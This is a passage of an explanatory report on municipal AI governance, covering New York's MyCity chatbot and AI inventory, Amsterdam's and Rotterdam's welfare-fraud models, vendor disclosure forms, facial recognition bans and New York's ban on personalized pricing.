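The city's MyCity chatbot is a good test of whether listing a tool helps to correct it. OTI launched it in the fall of 2023, mainly to answer business owners' questions about city rules. In March 2024 reporters at The Markup, a technology news site, asked it such questions and published its mistakes. According to its answers, employers could take a share of their workers' tips and landlords could refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers, both of which are illegal in New York.

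The reporters could find the chatbot without an inventory because anyone could use it on the city's website. An entry would not have revealed the chatbot's errors, since agencies do not have to report a tool's accuracy. OTI publishes each year's list by the end of the following March, so a tool first used in September 2023 did not have to appear until about the time the reporters published their story.

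Despite the press coverage, the city kept the chatbot online without quickly correcting it, and in 2025 expanded it to cover information from 311. In *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation*, the New York City Comptroller (2026), a city official separate from DiNapoli, found that the chatbot still gave inaccurate and inconsistent answers. The audit also concluded that the wider MyCity system had been poorly managed and had cost $100 million so far.

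The city shut the chatbot down in February 2026, a month after Mamdani replaced Adams as mayor. The entry published that March records the shutdown but not the reason for it or the chatbot's errors. OTI, which ran the chatbot, also compiles the inventory, so it was describing its own product.

Reporters and auditors found the errors by testing the chatbot, and the inventory had no visible role in this. The cause of the shutdown is less clear. It came nearly two years after the first reports, but much closer in time to the audit and the change of mayor.

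### San Francisco, Amsterdam and Helsinki

A San Francisco ordinance passed in December 2024 also requires the city to publish an inventory of the AI that its departments use, with details such as the vendor, the purpose and the training data. Like New York's, this inventory depends on departments to recognize and describe their own tools.

Amsterdam and Helsinki launched their registers together in September 2020. They began as voluntary projects with only a handful of entries each, including an Amsterdam system for finding illegal holiday rentals and Helsinki chatbots for health and parking questions. Each entry was meant to explain one system to residents. It described the data, how the software processed it, what the city had done about discrimination, how people supervised the system and what risks remained. It also gave a contact and invited feedback.

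The European form is better for a resident who wants to question a particular system, because New York's has no field for discrimination and no contact for each tool. But New York's gives a better picture of how widely a government uses algorithms. A reader of a short voluntary register cannot tell whether the city has few systems or has described only a few, and officials can begin with the ones least likely to cause trouble. In New York, an agency with no tools has to report zero, and someone can challenge that answer, as with the housing department's zero.

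### What inventories have changed

There is little evidence that many residents use New York's inventory. OTI held four public sessions about it at library branches in Queens in the summer of 2025. Each drew between 10 and 30 people, so the sessions reached at most 120 people in a city of more than eight million.

In response to feedback from those sessions, OTI asked agencies for more detail about data and vendors, and added questions about each tool's autonomy, how often the agency used it and where the public could read more. The change improved the inventory, but not the tools in it. Agencies must describe any updates they made to a tool during the year, and in the latest report they attributed none to a question or complaint from a reader. The entries mostly describe new data, vendors' upgrades and routine maintenance. Amsterdam's best-known reversal, over a model for screening welfare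 applicants, followed a pilot that the city itself had run.

An entry can still give a reader something to act on. According to the health department's entry for its search of restaurant reviews, the department has received no data for the tool since January 31, 2025, and cannot fix the problem without more resources. The entry also lists the tool as used "Daily". A council member who read this could ask whether the department needs money for the tool or should retire it.

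Defenders of inventories reply that oversight requires a list, and that the list was never meant to replace it. Ray Legendre, OTI's spokesman, called the record number of tools a "foundation." DiNapoli's criticism rests on a similar premise, because he faults the city for lacking a complete inventory. Private hiring has no such list, and the companies that DiNapoli's office reviewed had all chosen to publish bias audits. An auditor of the city government, by contrast, can start with answers from 58 agencies, including those that claim to use no AI tools.

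The reply is convincing for a new inventory, but New York has been compiling lists since 2020 and still does not check them independently or require risk assessments. Another danger is that officials will treat the list itself as oversight, as OTI's response to the follow-up audit suggests.

The GUARD Act strengthens the defenders' argument because it requires the new office to publish a list of every AI system it has assessed before use. Anyone could then compare that list with the Local Law 35 report to find tools that agencies use but the office has not assessed.

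## Testing and approving city systems before use

A city has more power over the algorithms it uses than over those private employers use. It can order its staff to hand over data, write conditions into a contract, test a system on a limited number of cases and refuse to deploy it. New York's DCWP, by contrast, cannot stop an employer from using a hiring tool that does badly in its audit.

Amsterdam used most of these powers on Smart Check, a model for flagging welfare applications that needed investigation, and abandoned it after a trial in 2023. Rotterdam had the same powers but used a similar model on residents for about four years before outside auditors reported on it.

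### What Amsterdam wanted from Smart Check

A caseworker in Amsterdam reads each welfare application and sends doubtful ones to the city's investigators, who can request bank records, summon applicants to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to a city official's figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). MIT Technology Review, the newspaper Trouw and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports jointly investigated the story.

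The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, since recipients may have to repay money they were not entitled to.

The model used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of registered addresses. It was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each fact, so staff can see what raised a score. Staff looked more closely at any application that scored above 0.56. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postal codes.

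They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, so if investigators had wrongly faulted one ethnic group more often than others, the model could learn to do the same.

### Choosing a definition of fairness

A model can be fair by one measure and unfair by another. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives four measures for the first version of Smart Check:

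| Measure | What it counts | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged, as a share of flagged applicants | 39.6% | 33.3% |

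The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures. On the last, it treated Dutch applicants worse, because a larger share of the flags on them were mistakes.

Amsterdam chose the false positive share because officials reasoned that a needless investigation does real harm and that each group should bear an equal share of that harm. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it focused too narrowly on the model's efficiency.

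The city's choice of measure made the first model look less unequal than it was for applicants who did not need investigating. By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30 percent more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. Among only those who did not need investigating, they were about 70 percent more likely. The figures imply that about 40 of every 100 non-Dutch applicants in the data did not need investigating, compared with about 53 of every 100 Dutch applicants, so the wrongful flags in the non-Dutch group fell on a smaller share of people.

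Still, a city can learn more about a tool's mistakes from any of these measures of error than from New York's impact ratios. Amsterdam could count mistakes because its staff could investigate the flagged applications and see which flags were justified.

### Reweighting the first model

The city tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. Besides the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, they found that people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. Men were 14 percent more likely than women to be wrongly flagged.

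The city also ran the same test on its caseworkers, which governments rarely do. The caseworkers' mistakes affected women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had warranted investigation, they gave less weight to those of applicants with a non-Western nationality and more to those of applicants with a Western nationality. They did the opposite for cases that had not warranted investigation. This weakened the link in the training data between facts common among non-Western applicants and a need for investigation.

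This almost closed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants on the city's chosen measure. Internal tests also found the model 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers at spotting applications that needed scrutiny. But the correction addressed only nationality. Men remained as likely as before to be wrongly flagged, and the gap between parents and other applicants widened, as did the gap in the false discovery rate. When groups differ in how often they need investigating, an imperfect model generally can't equalize all of these measures at once.

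### Objections from welfare recipients and an adviser

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. City staff presented the plan in late 2021 to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop the project.

The council called the model disproportionate because only about 3 percent of welfare applications were fraudulent, but it would process everyone's data. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, members also considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of risk and objected to the lack of democratic control. Smart Check was also meant to find honest mistakes, so the fraud rate alone does not show how much it might have found, though this does not answer the privacy objection.

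The developers removed age and other variables in response, but the city continued the project, so the people Smart Check would judge could change the model but not stop it. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that any version would have won over the whole council, because members feared another scandal. The national government had resigned in 2021 after wrongly accusing tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of an algorithm.

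Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, raised the more technical objection that equal results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants could hide unequal results for migrant women, or for migrant women in certain neighborhoods. Such biases would be hard to detect. He also doubted that a city should judge people by the past behavior of others, and in November 2023 he recommended ending the project.

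### What happened in the pilot

Smart Check first scored real applications in a pilot that ran from April through August 2023, according to Çapkurt (2025) in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG*, a Dutch article on legal protection against risk profiling. Applicants learned of the model from the application form and could opt out, though none did. The model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408 of them, or 26 percent. An employee went through a checklist for each flagged application and decided whether an investigator should see it, so a wrongful flag could now lead to a real investigation.

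Accounts of the model's accuracy conflict. The journalists found that the model led to more investigations than before and was barely more likely than caseworkers to pick out applications that needed investigating. openresearch.amsterdam reports that it appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives. Çapkurt also calls it more effective, citing the city's final evaluation. Çapkurt is vice-chair of the Personal Data Commission, which had approved the project.

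The dispute may be hard to settle because of how the pilot was designed. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city had no human decisions on the same applications to compare with the model's. The Pulitzer Center version says a person reviewed each application at the same time. If Lighthouse is right, anyone judging the model had to compare it with caseworkers' earlier screening of different applicants.

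The cutoff was at least part of the problem. The model was trained on data in which more than half of the cases had warranted investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of beneficiaries. Lighthouse concluded that a higher cutoff would have easily fixed the excess of flags.

The bias had reversed direction, which was harder to explain. Women were now 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants. The journalists also found a higher risk for applicants with children, a group the city had not checked. The city's own bias analysis was inconclusive.

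The pilot had too few cases to establish or rule out bias against women, so "inconclusive" is a reasonable description of the gap between women and men. Suppose half of the 1,582 applicants were women and half of the 408 flags were wrong. A 22 percent gap would then mean that about 112 women and 92 men were wrongly flagged. Even if the model was equally likely to wrongly flag women and men, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 13 percent of the time.

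### The decision to stop

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, announced that he was stopping the pilot. The city had required the model to avoid unintended discrimination and could not be certain that it did. De Koning and others on the project wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. Council members accepted the alderman's decision in April 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

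Çapkurt objects that nobody can rule out bias with certainty, and that what matters is how much of it is acceptable. This is a fair criticism of the city's condition, which no model could have met. If the city had set, before the pilot, a maximum gap and a minimum number of cases, the alderman would have had a test that could distinguish good models from bad ones.

The decision also returned screening to caseworkers, although the city's own test had found that their mistakes fell more heavily on women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called the outcome "a bit like no decision". Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by mid-2025.

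### Rotterdam's model and its late examination

Rotterdam began using its own welfare model in 2017. According to Lighthouse Reports, the city built it with the consulting firm Accenture to help decide which of about 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills, neighborhood and caseworkers' subjective assessments. Amsterdam's designers deliberately left out several of these.

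The first thorough outside examination came in 2021 from Rekenkamer Rotterdam, the local court of audit, which checks the city government's work. Its report, *gekleurde technologie*, found that nobody had overall responsibility for the city's algorithms and that the city did not evaluate whether they worked better than older methods. It also warned that low literacy could stand in for other characteristics and bias the results. Residents called in for a new check could not properly see what part the model had played.

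The city accepted all six of the court's recommendations. The trade union FNV and the civil rights group Platform Burgerrechten (2021) asked the city council to halt such profiling until it was clear whether and how the city could do it lawfully. Rotterdam paused the model in mid-2021. The Rainforest Journalism Fund, which republished a later investigation of the model, attributes the pause to the auditors' findings.

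That investigation, published in 2023 by Lighthouse Reports and its partners, measured the model's bias against women, parents and non-native Dutch speakers, among others. Rotterdam told the journalists that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. The city had paused the model about two years before the investigation came out, although according to the Pulitzer Center story, the investigation forced the suspension.

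Amsterdam and Rotterdam both eventually stopped using their models. Amsterdam stopped after a live test on 1,582 applications. Rotterdam used its model for about four years to help select people for investigation before pausing it. Both cities worked under the same national welfare system, so the difference came mostly from their choices about when to test.

### What vendors disclose to city buyers

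Amsterdam built Smart Check itself, so it had the model and the training data. When a city buys its AI, what it can examine depends largely on what the vendor agrees to provide. Companies were reluctant to answer questions from San José, California, about privacy and data use, according to the city's *Government AI Coalition* page. San José's staff found that other governments had the same problem, and in November 2023 they held a first meeting of about 50 agencies. The resulting GovAI Coalition now has more than 600 public-sector members.

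The GovAI Coalition hopes that vendors will find it harder to refuse many governments than one. In March 2024 it published standard contract clauses and the AI FactSheet, a form that vendors fill in during purchasing. A Carnegie Endowment article (2024), co-written by a San José employee, singled out these two documents as critical to reforming how governments buy AI. The FactSheet has 23 open-ended questions about topics such as the system's purpose, training data and performance. Under the terms of the *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, the coalition keeps the answers in a registry and may publish them.

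The answers often lack detail. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 vendors and public employees for *Disclosure or Marketing?*. The researchers volunteered with the coalition and worked with its leaders, which makes their critical findings more credible.

- Intended use: 16 of the 39 FactSheets got the top score for explaining what the system was for and where its limits lay.
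- Training data: 22 got the lowest score. One vendor wrote only that its data was "collected with proprietary methods".
- Performance: 21 gave no results, and 18 of these mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, without a number. None of the tests that vendors did report used public data, so a city could not repeat them.

Some vendors answered the question about performance with figures on time saved, such as a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time". These figures may help a city decide whether a product is worth its price, but they do not measure the accuracy of the reports.

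Vendors told the researchers they feared that competitors would obtain their answers through public records requests. Many also build on another company's model and can't find out what data went into it. Vendors have another reason to write for customers, because a buyer may first learn about a product from its FactSheet in the searchable registry. The coalition mainly checks that the forms are complete and leaves individual governments to judge whether the answers are accurate.

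There is little evidence so far that FactSheets have led cities to refuse or delay purchases. Kuehnert and colleagues' closest example of a changed system is one agency's account of a vendor that gave an imperfect but honest answer because it did not expect the agency to use the answer against it. They write that this openness let the agency and vendor keep improving the system. They conclude that a FactSheet works as the start of a conversation and recommend that the coalition not certify products based on it alone. Cities would still need pilots, independent audits or their own tests.

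A FactSheet completed just before the Smart Check pilot could have truthfully reported a 20 percent gain in accuracy and nearly equal treatment of Western and non-Western applicants. The problems appeared only when the model scored live applications.

Cities could get more leverage from contracts than from asking questions. The Federation of American Scientists notes that some government contracts last a decade or more. Writing for states, it recommends standard AI clauses and would require vendors to provide fact sheets to win or renew a contract. Vendors have much less reason to disclose bad results once they have a contract, so a city would do best to demand test results before it signs and reserve the right to end the contract if later results are poor.

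### When the council must approve surveillance technology

Amsterdam's council members learned of Smart Check only in the month the pilot was due to begin, after years of development. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that the city was informing the council without asking it to vote.

Some American cities require a council vote on surveillance technology. Oakland, California, passed such a law in 2018. A department that wants to acquire a surveillance tool, such as a license plate reader, must first write a report on its likely effects and a policy for its use. The city's Privacy Advisory Commission reviews both documents in public and makes a recommendation. The city council then decides whether the benefits outweigh the costs. If it approves the tool, the department must report on its use every year.

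The best-known surveillance system that Oakland's council cut back, the Domain Awareness Center, predates this law. The city had planned the center to combine feeds from cameras and other sensors across Oakland. After months of protest, the council voted in March 2014 to limit it to the port and airport. The dispute led the city to create the privacy commission.

Seattle's history is similar. In February 2013 the mayor canceled the police department's drone program after a public outcry, before the drones were in regular use. The city passed its first surveillance law the next month and a stronger one in 2017. The 2017 law also covered equipment that departments already had, so the council reviewed some police tools years after officers began using them.

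In both cities, public protest stopped or shrank a system, and the formal approval process came afterward. With that process, later decisions depend less on whether residents happen to hear of a plan in time. Its effect is hard to measure because a department may drop or rewrite a weak proposal before it reaches a vote. Oakland's commission only advises, so the council can approve a system over its objections.

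These laws would probably not have covered Smart Check, which scored information from application forms and city records. A city could require the same vote for any system that decides whom officials investigate.

### Whether a city can judge itself

Smart Check went through every step of accountability. The city tested and disclosed it, welfare recipients contested it and won some changes, and an elected official ended it. Outsiders usually cannot observe even the testing of a private hiring tool. This comparison makes cities look a little better than they should, because an employer may also test a tool and reject it in private.

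Amsterdam can be criticized for judging its own product, since it chose the definition of fairness, ran the tests and decided what the results meant. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry for Smart Check shows how this can go wrong. It lists the model as out of use, but still presents it as fairer than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and better than staff at choosing cases. These claims predate the pilot, and the entry omits the pilot's results, even though its last edit was in September 2025.

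A city may also fail to recognize which of its systems need close examination. Amsterdam said that three algorithms, including one for detecting illegal subletting, did not profile people, but the city's court of audit studied them and concluded that all three did. According to Çapkurt, the court suggested that officials and vendors disliked associating their algorithms with the word "profiling". Çapkurt points out that safeguards for profiling depend on officials recognizing that they are doing it.

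Self-assessment can be realistic. In *Werken aan verantwoorde algoritmisering* (Wieringa, Elschot and colleagues, 2023), Rotterdam's evaluation of how it governs algorithms, city staff wrote that the foundation was in place but that the system still had to mature. The court of audit also saw progress when it later returned to the subject at the council's request. Gemeente.nu, a Dutch news site on local government, described this second report as critical but considerably milder than the first.

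Outsiders can check a system only if they can get the evidence. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports requested Amsterdam's code and documents in January 2023, and the city complied at once, whereas similar requests elsewhere had taken them more than a year. European privacy law kept the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests for city staff to run on the real data and received only the totals, as Lighthouse's *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes.

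They still had to trust the city to run the tests honestly, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. But this gave them far more than auditors of New York's hiring tools usually get, and other cities could offer the same arrangement to a court of audit or a university.

Pressure from other political parties, which an employer's head of recruitment does not face, also played a part. Groot Wassink later told the council that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed the algorithm to be heavily biased, and that other parties would rightly have criticized him.

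A city's internal control over its own systems can therefore produce more accountability than Local Law 144 does, but only if the city chooses to use it. Rotterdam could have tested its model for bias in 2017 and did not. If a rule required a live trial and outside access to the results before full use, the department that wants the system would no longer decide whether to test it.

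## Bans on police facial recognition and personalized pricing

Some cities have banned particular uses of AI outright instead of testing each system before deciding whether to approve it. The first bans covered facial recognition by the cities' own police. In 2026 Seattle and New York banned personalized pricing, also called surveillance pricing, in which a company uses a shopper's personal data to set that shopper's price.

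Violations of a ban are usually easier to define than violations of a duty to audit. Under Local Law 144, DCWP may have to establish how much weight a recruiter gives to a score before it can treat a missing audit as a violation. Under a ban on facial recognition, a single search is a violation, regardless of how accurate the software is or how much the officer relied on the result. But someone still has to find out about the search, which can be difficult because the officer has good reason not to record it.

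### What San Francisco and Portland banned

San Francisco was the first US city to ban its own departments from using facial recognition. The Board of Supervisors approved the ban eight to one in May 2019, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco passes ban on police and city use*. Supervisor Aaron Peskin, who championed the ban, said "we can have good policing without being a police state", the Las Vegas Review-Journal reported in *Use of facial recognition technology banned in San Francisco*.

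Under San Francisco's ban, no department may "obtain, retain, access, or use" facial recognition technology or any information obtained from it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *San Francisco Bans Facial Recognition Technology Amidst Wave of Government Scrutiny* (2019). Because the ban covers information, an officer breaks the law even by accepting the result of a search that another police force ran.

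The ban has large exceptions. It does not apply to federal agencies at the airport and the port, or to businesses and residents. The police may still collect footage from private cameras.

Portland, Oregon, went further in September 2020. It banned facial recognition by city bureaus and, from January 2021, by private businesses in places open to the public, such as shops and restaurants. The private ban exempts uses that another law requires, unlocking one's own phone or computer, and face detection in social media apps. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for damages or $1,000 for each day of the violation, whichever is greater. New York's hiring law gives job applicants no such right. But shoppers in Portland must first learn that a store's cameras use facial recognition, and they cannot tell by looking at them.

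### Searches that other police forces ran

In May 2024 a Washington Post investigation by MacMillan (2024) found that officers in San Francisco and Austin, Texas, had repeatedly asked other law enforcement agencies to run searches that their own cities had banned. The technology blog Techdirt reproduces the counts:

| City | Year of ban | Known outside searches | Result | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
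| San Francisco | 2019 | At least 5 | No matches | The police department's summary for the city's supervisors |
| Austin | 2020 | At least 13 | Some apparent matches | Public records requests and confidential sources |

San Francisco's police admitted to getting around the ban six times and blamed most of the violations on two officers, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use*.

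Both counts are minimums, because San Francisco's comes from the department that broke the rule and Austin's includes only what reporters could obtain. Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's former district attorney, thought secrecy was the main problem. Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others* quotes him as saying, "Police are using it but not saying they are using it."

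KALW's *A recent lawsuit claims SFPD is violating facial recognition bans* (2024) reported that Secure Justice, a nonprofit, sued San Francisco in July 2024, alleging that the police had violated the ban many times over four years. The group had received documents in 2021 that it said confirmed the practice. 48 hills' *A move to undermine SF's law that controls police surveillance* names two of the outside bodies in the complaint, the police in neighboring Daly City and a regional intelligence center that federal and state agencies share. The suit also accuses the police of failing to give required notice in 42 instances, which is not a count of searches.

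Before suing under the San Francisco ordinance, a resident must notify the city and give it 30 days to fix the problem. This works well for a missing policy or report, which the city can still write, but not for a search an officer has already run, which the city can only promise not to repeat.

### Looser rules in New Orleans and San Francisco

New Orleans banned facial recognition in December 2020 and relaxed the ban in July 2022, after a rise in violent crime. Police could then request a search for a particular suspect in a violent crime. Staff at a state-run center had to check any match, and the police had to report their use of the technology to the city council. Politico found that the police obtained only 15 such searches between October 2022 and August 2023. Nine produced no match, and three of the other six pointed to the wrong person.

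Meanwhile, officers were getting far more help from Project NOLA, a private nonprofit with a network of cameras around the city. The Washington Post reported in May 2025 that more than 200 of these cameras scanned the faces of passersby, compared them with a watch list and sent alerts to officers' phones. The practice began in early 2023 and contributed to at least 34 arrests. The police did not disclose it in their reports to the council. Anne Kirkpatrick, the police superintendent, had the automatic alerts stopped in April 2025 while the department reviewed whether they complied with the city's rules.

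This moved searches from one office to another, and it also meant that far more people had their faces scanned. Under the procedure that the council had approved, a detective requests a search using a picture of one suspect, whereas Project NOLA's cameras checked everyone who walked by.

San Francisco voters loosened the city's rules in March 2024 by approving Proposition E, which Mayor London Breed had put on the ballot amid concern about crime. The measure lets the police use drones equipped with facial recognition, according to SFist (2024). Biometric Update's *Voters likely pass facial recognition freedoms for police in San Francisco* described it as significantly deregulating police use of the technology. Voters did not have the findings of the Post's investigation, which appeared two months later.

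Both cities loosened their rules because of crime, not because of new evidence that the software had become more accurate. Defenders of the change can reply that the original bans were absolute and that a city may reasonably want to use the technology for murders but not for shoplifting. New Orleans tried that compromise, but enforcement was weak because the city relied on the police to report their own searches, and the police left the largest program out of their reports.

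### Whether the bans reduced facial recognition

To test whether a ban reduces police use of facial recognition, a researcher would compare the total number of searches before and after the ban, counting both those the department runs itself and those others run for it.

San Francisco has almost no figures on police facial recognition from before its 2019 ban. Its police were not using the technology when the ban passed, as MIT Technology Review noted at the time, though they had tested it between 2013 and 2017, according to TechRadar's *San Francisco has banned police from using facial recognition*. The department's own use could therefore hardly fall, and there is no published count of the searches that outside agencies ran for it before 2019. The five or six known searches since the ban could have replaced ones that officers would have run themselves, or they could continue an earlier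 practice of asking other agencies to run searches.

New York City has no ban, and its police department reported 9,850 requests for facial recognition searches in 2019. At the same rate per resident, San Francisco's police would have made about 1,000 requests a year. Even if they made ten times as many forbidden searches as they admitted, the total would be about 60 over several years. The ban probably kept use well below what it could have been, although San Francisco's police might have used the technology sparingly anyway.

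A ban can reduce the number of searches, but those that moved elsewhere weakened accountability because they are harder to examine. If a San Francisco officer asks Daly City for a search, San Francisco's supervisors have no control over Daly City's software, its error rate or its records. A defendant may never learn that facial recognition was used in the case.

Agencies that run facial recognition searches for others usually log who requested them, so a city with a ban could ask every year for the entries for its own officers. These logs would not have exposed Project NOLA, where nobody had to request a search, but a city could also require its police to disclose every organization that sends them alerts.

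### New York's ban on personalized pricing

New York's council voted 44 to 5 on November 12, 2026, to ban personalized pricing, according to Smalley's *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (2026). Seattle was the first city to pass such a ban. Its council approved the ban 7 to 2 on September 22, according to KIRO 7's *City of Seattle votes to ban grocery retailers from using personal data* (2026), and it became law in October.

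Seattle's ban covers groceries and other essential items, as described in Consumer Reports' *Seattle City Council votes to ban surveillance pricing in sale of groceries*. New York's is broader and covers goods and services in general, both online and in stores. It defines surveillance pricing by three features, which intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 891* (2026) summarizes:

- An algorithm sets the price, completely or in part.
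- The algorithm uses personal data.
- Different customers get different prices for the same goods or services.

The bill permits "bona fide" discounts and exempts certain regulated activity. DCWP can fine a company up to $1,000 per violation. Mayor Mamdani supports the bill, but in early December intro.nyc still listed it as awaiting his signature.

New York State had already tried disclosure. Since November 10, 2025, businesses there have had to tell customers when an algorithm uses their personal data to set a price. *New York Takes On Surveillance and Dynamic Pricing*, from the NYC Food Policy Center, cites critics who point out that shoppers often cannot tell when a company has left out the notice. A shopper who does see the notice still pays the same price. The state legislature passed its own ban in June 2026, but Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed it by mid-November.

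### How common personalized pricing is

Smalley notes that public evidence of personalized pricing by grocery stores, ride-hailing companies and airlines is limited. Many people suspect these businesses of it, but many of the companies under scrutiny deny it. In October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission ordered nine companies to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay.

The clearest examples of personalized pricing involve location. *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data* (Kim, 2026) describes an investigation, cited by the council, in which Target's app priced a 55-inch television at $499 or $599 depending on where the shopper stood. Target paid $5 million in 2022 to settle a lawsuit by California district attorneys over prices that changed with a customer's location. The council also cited a whistleblower from a ride-hailing company,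 who said its app charged people more when their phone batteries were low.

Consumer Reports and two partners published the most systematic test in December 2025. Nearly 400 people shopped for the same basket of goods at the same time on Instacart, a grocery delivery service. They saw different prices for the same products from the same store, with gaps of up to 23 percent on some items. Consumer Reports estimated that such differences could cost a family more than $1,200 a year.

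The $1,200 estimate is probably too high for an average household, because a test that shows some shoppers a higher price shows others a lower one. It better fits a family that regularly gets the high price. EPIC (2026), which testified for the New York bill, treated it as the increase for an average household.

Soon after the test appeared, Instacart announced that it would stop showing different shoppers different prices for groceries. Publicity changed its practice before either city had a ban. But Instacart told Consumer Reports that stores and food brands could keep testing different promotions and discounts on customers through the platform, and New York's ban has an exception for discounts.

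### Why violations will be hard to prove

Suppose two neighbors order the same cereal from the same store, and one pays $4.00 while the other pays $4.40. The store may have raised the price between the two orders, or it may be testing prices on randomly chosen shoppers. It may also have charged the second neighbor more because its software predicted from his browsing that he would pay more. Only the third explanation clearly breaks New York's ban, but an outsider can't tell which one is correct.

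Most shoppers would not notice personalized pricing, because they see only their own price. The Chief's *Council bans companies from pricing based on personal data* (2026) reports that individualized prices may look like standard rates and that DCWP will be able to investigate complaints. If the agency waited for complaints before acting, enforcement would have the same weakness as it does under Local Law 144.

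Two differences favor the pricing ban. Anyone can test a shopping app by recruiting volunteers, as Consumer Reports did, but an outsider cannot easily send hundreds of matched applications through an employer's software. Also, once DCWP suspects a company, it can demand records of which data went into the company's prices. WilmerHale advises companies to identify any pricing models that use personal data before the department contacts them.

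DCWP asked the council in June to let consumers sue companies themselves (Levine, 2026, *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*). The published summary of the final bill mentions only enforcement by DCWP.

### Discounts as a way around the ban

Companies may also be able to keep charging people different prices without breaking the ban. Consumer Reports' *New York City expected to become the second city in the nation* warns that the bill lets retailers use a customer's shopping history to decide who gets a discount. In its example, a store leaves a tired parent out of a diaper promotion because the parent orders rush delivery of baby products in the middle of the night and probably won't compare prices.

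Put numbers on that example. The store wants the parent to pay $30 for diapers and everyone else to pay $25.

| Method | Listed price for the parent | Listed price for others | Discount for others | What the parent pays | What others pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized price | $30 | $25 | None | $30 | $25 |
| Personalized discount | $30 | $30 | $5 | $30 | $25 |

The bill bans the first method. Under the second, each customer pays the same as under the first, but the store can call it a promotion. DCWP would have to argue that the discount was not bona fide, perhaps because hardly anyone paid the full $30. Consumer Reports says it has already found Uber and Lyft advertising discounts from what appeared to be inflated original prices.

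Consumer Reports identified a second gap in the bill, which allows retailers to use location data to adjust prices for local supply and demand. A delivery service could therefore charge more in a neighborhood with few grocery stores and poor public transit, where residents have less choice.

### What businesses objected to

The Partnership for New York City, which represents large employers, opposed the bill at a June hearing for nearly the opposite reason. *Partnership Testimony on Int. 891* (2026) argued that the ban would end discounts that customers like, such as birthday offers, "we miss you" coupons and price cuts for people who leave items in an online cart. The Partnership thought the exceptions were so narrow and vague that companies would also drop lawful offers to avoid legal risk.

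This testimony concerned the June draft, and the final bill explicitly allows loyalty programs, buy-one-get-one-free offers, and discounts for groups such as veterans and students. Uber still objected after the vote. Its spokesman, Josh Gold, told Kim that the law would make it harder for small restaurants to reach customers, because Uber Eats lets them offer discounts based on people's searches and earlier orders. Speaker Julie Menin, who sponsored the bill, replied that it would not affect discounts. Consumer Reports agrees that the bill would still allow discounts based on earlier orders, but considers this a flaw. If both are right, Uber's objection and the ban are both weak.

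The Partnership also objected to the penalties. A company that sets millions of individual prices a month could in theory owe $1 billion for a million violations at $1,000 each. DCWP is very unlikely to seek that much, and the final bill gives small businesses a chance to correct violations before they are fined. Still, the potential penalties are much larger than under the hiring law.

The trade group NetChoice argued that national companies would have to build a separate compliance system for one city's definition. Grace Gedye, a policy analyst at Consumer Reports, expects some of them to change their prices nationwide instead. A company that earns little from personalized prices may drop them everywhere, while one that earns a lot has reason to pay for a separate system for New York.

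Levine, by contrast, testified that small businesses lose under the present system because they cannot collect as much data as large companies or spend millions on pricing software. His argument is convincing for a corner shop that sets one price for everyone, but less convincing for a restaurant that depends on Uber Eats to send its coupons.

The best guide to a possible lawsuit is the National Retail Federation's challenge to the state's disclosure law. The federation asked a federal court to block the law, arguing that forcing stores to post a notice violated their First Amendment right to free speech. Olshan's *New York’s Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act Is Now in Effect* reports that the challenge delayed the law for several months but failed. A ban on a pricing practice would raise a different question because it does not force anyone to post a message.

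### Rent-setting software as an earlier test

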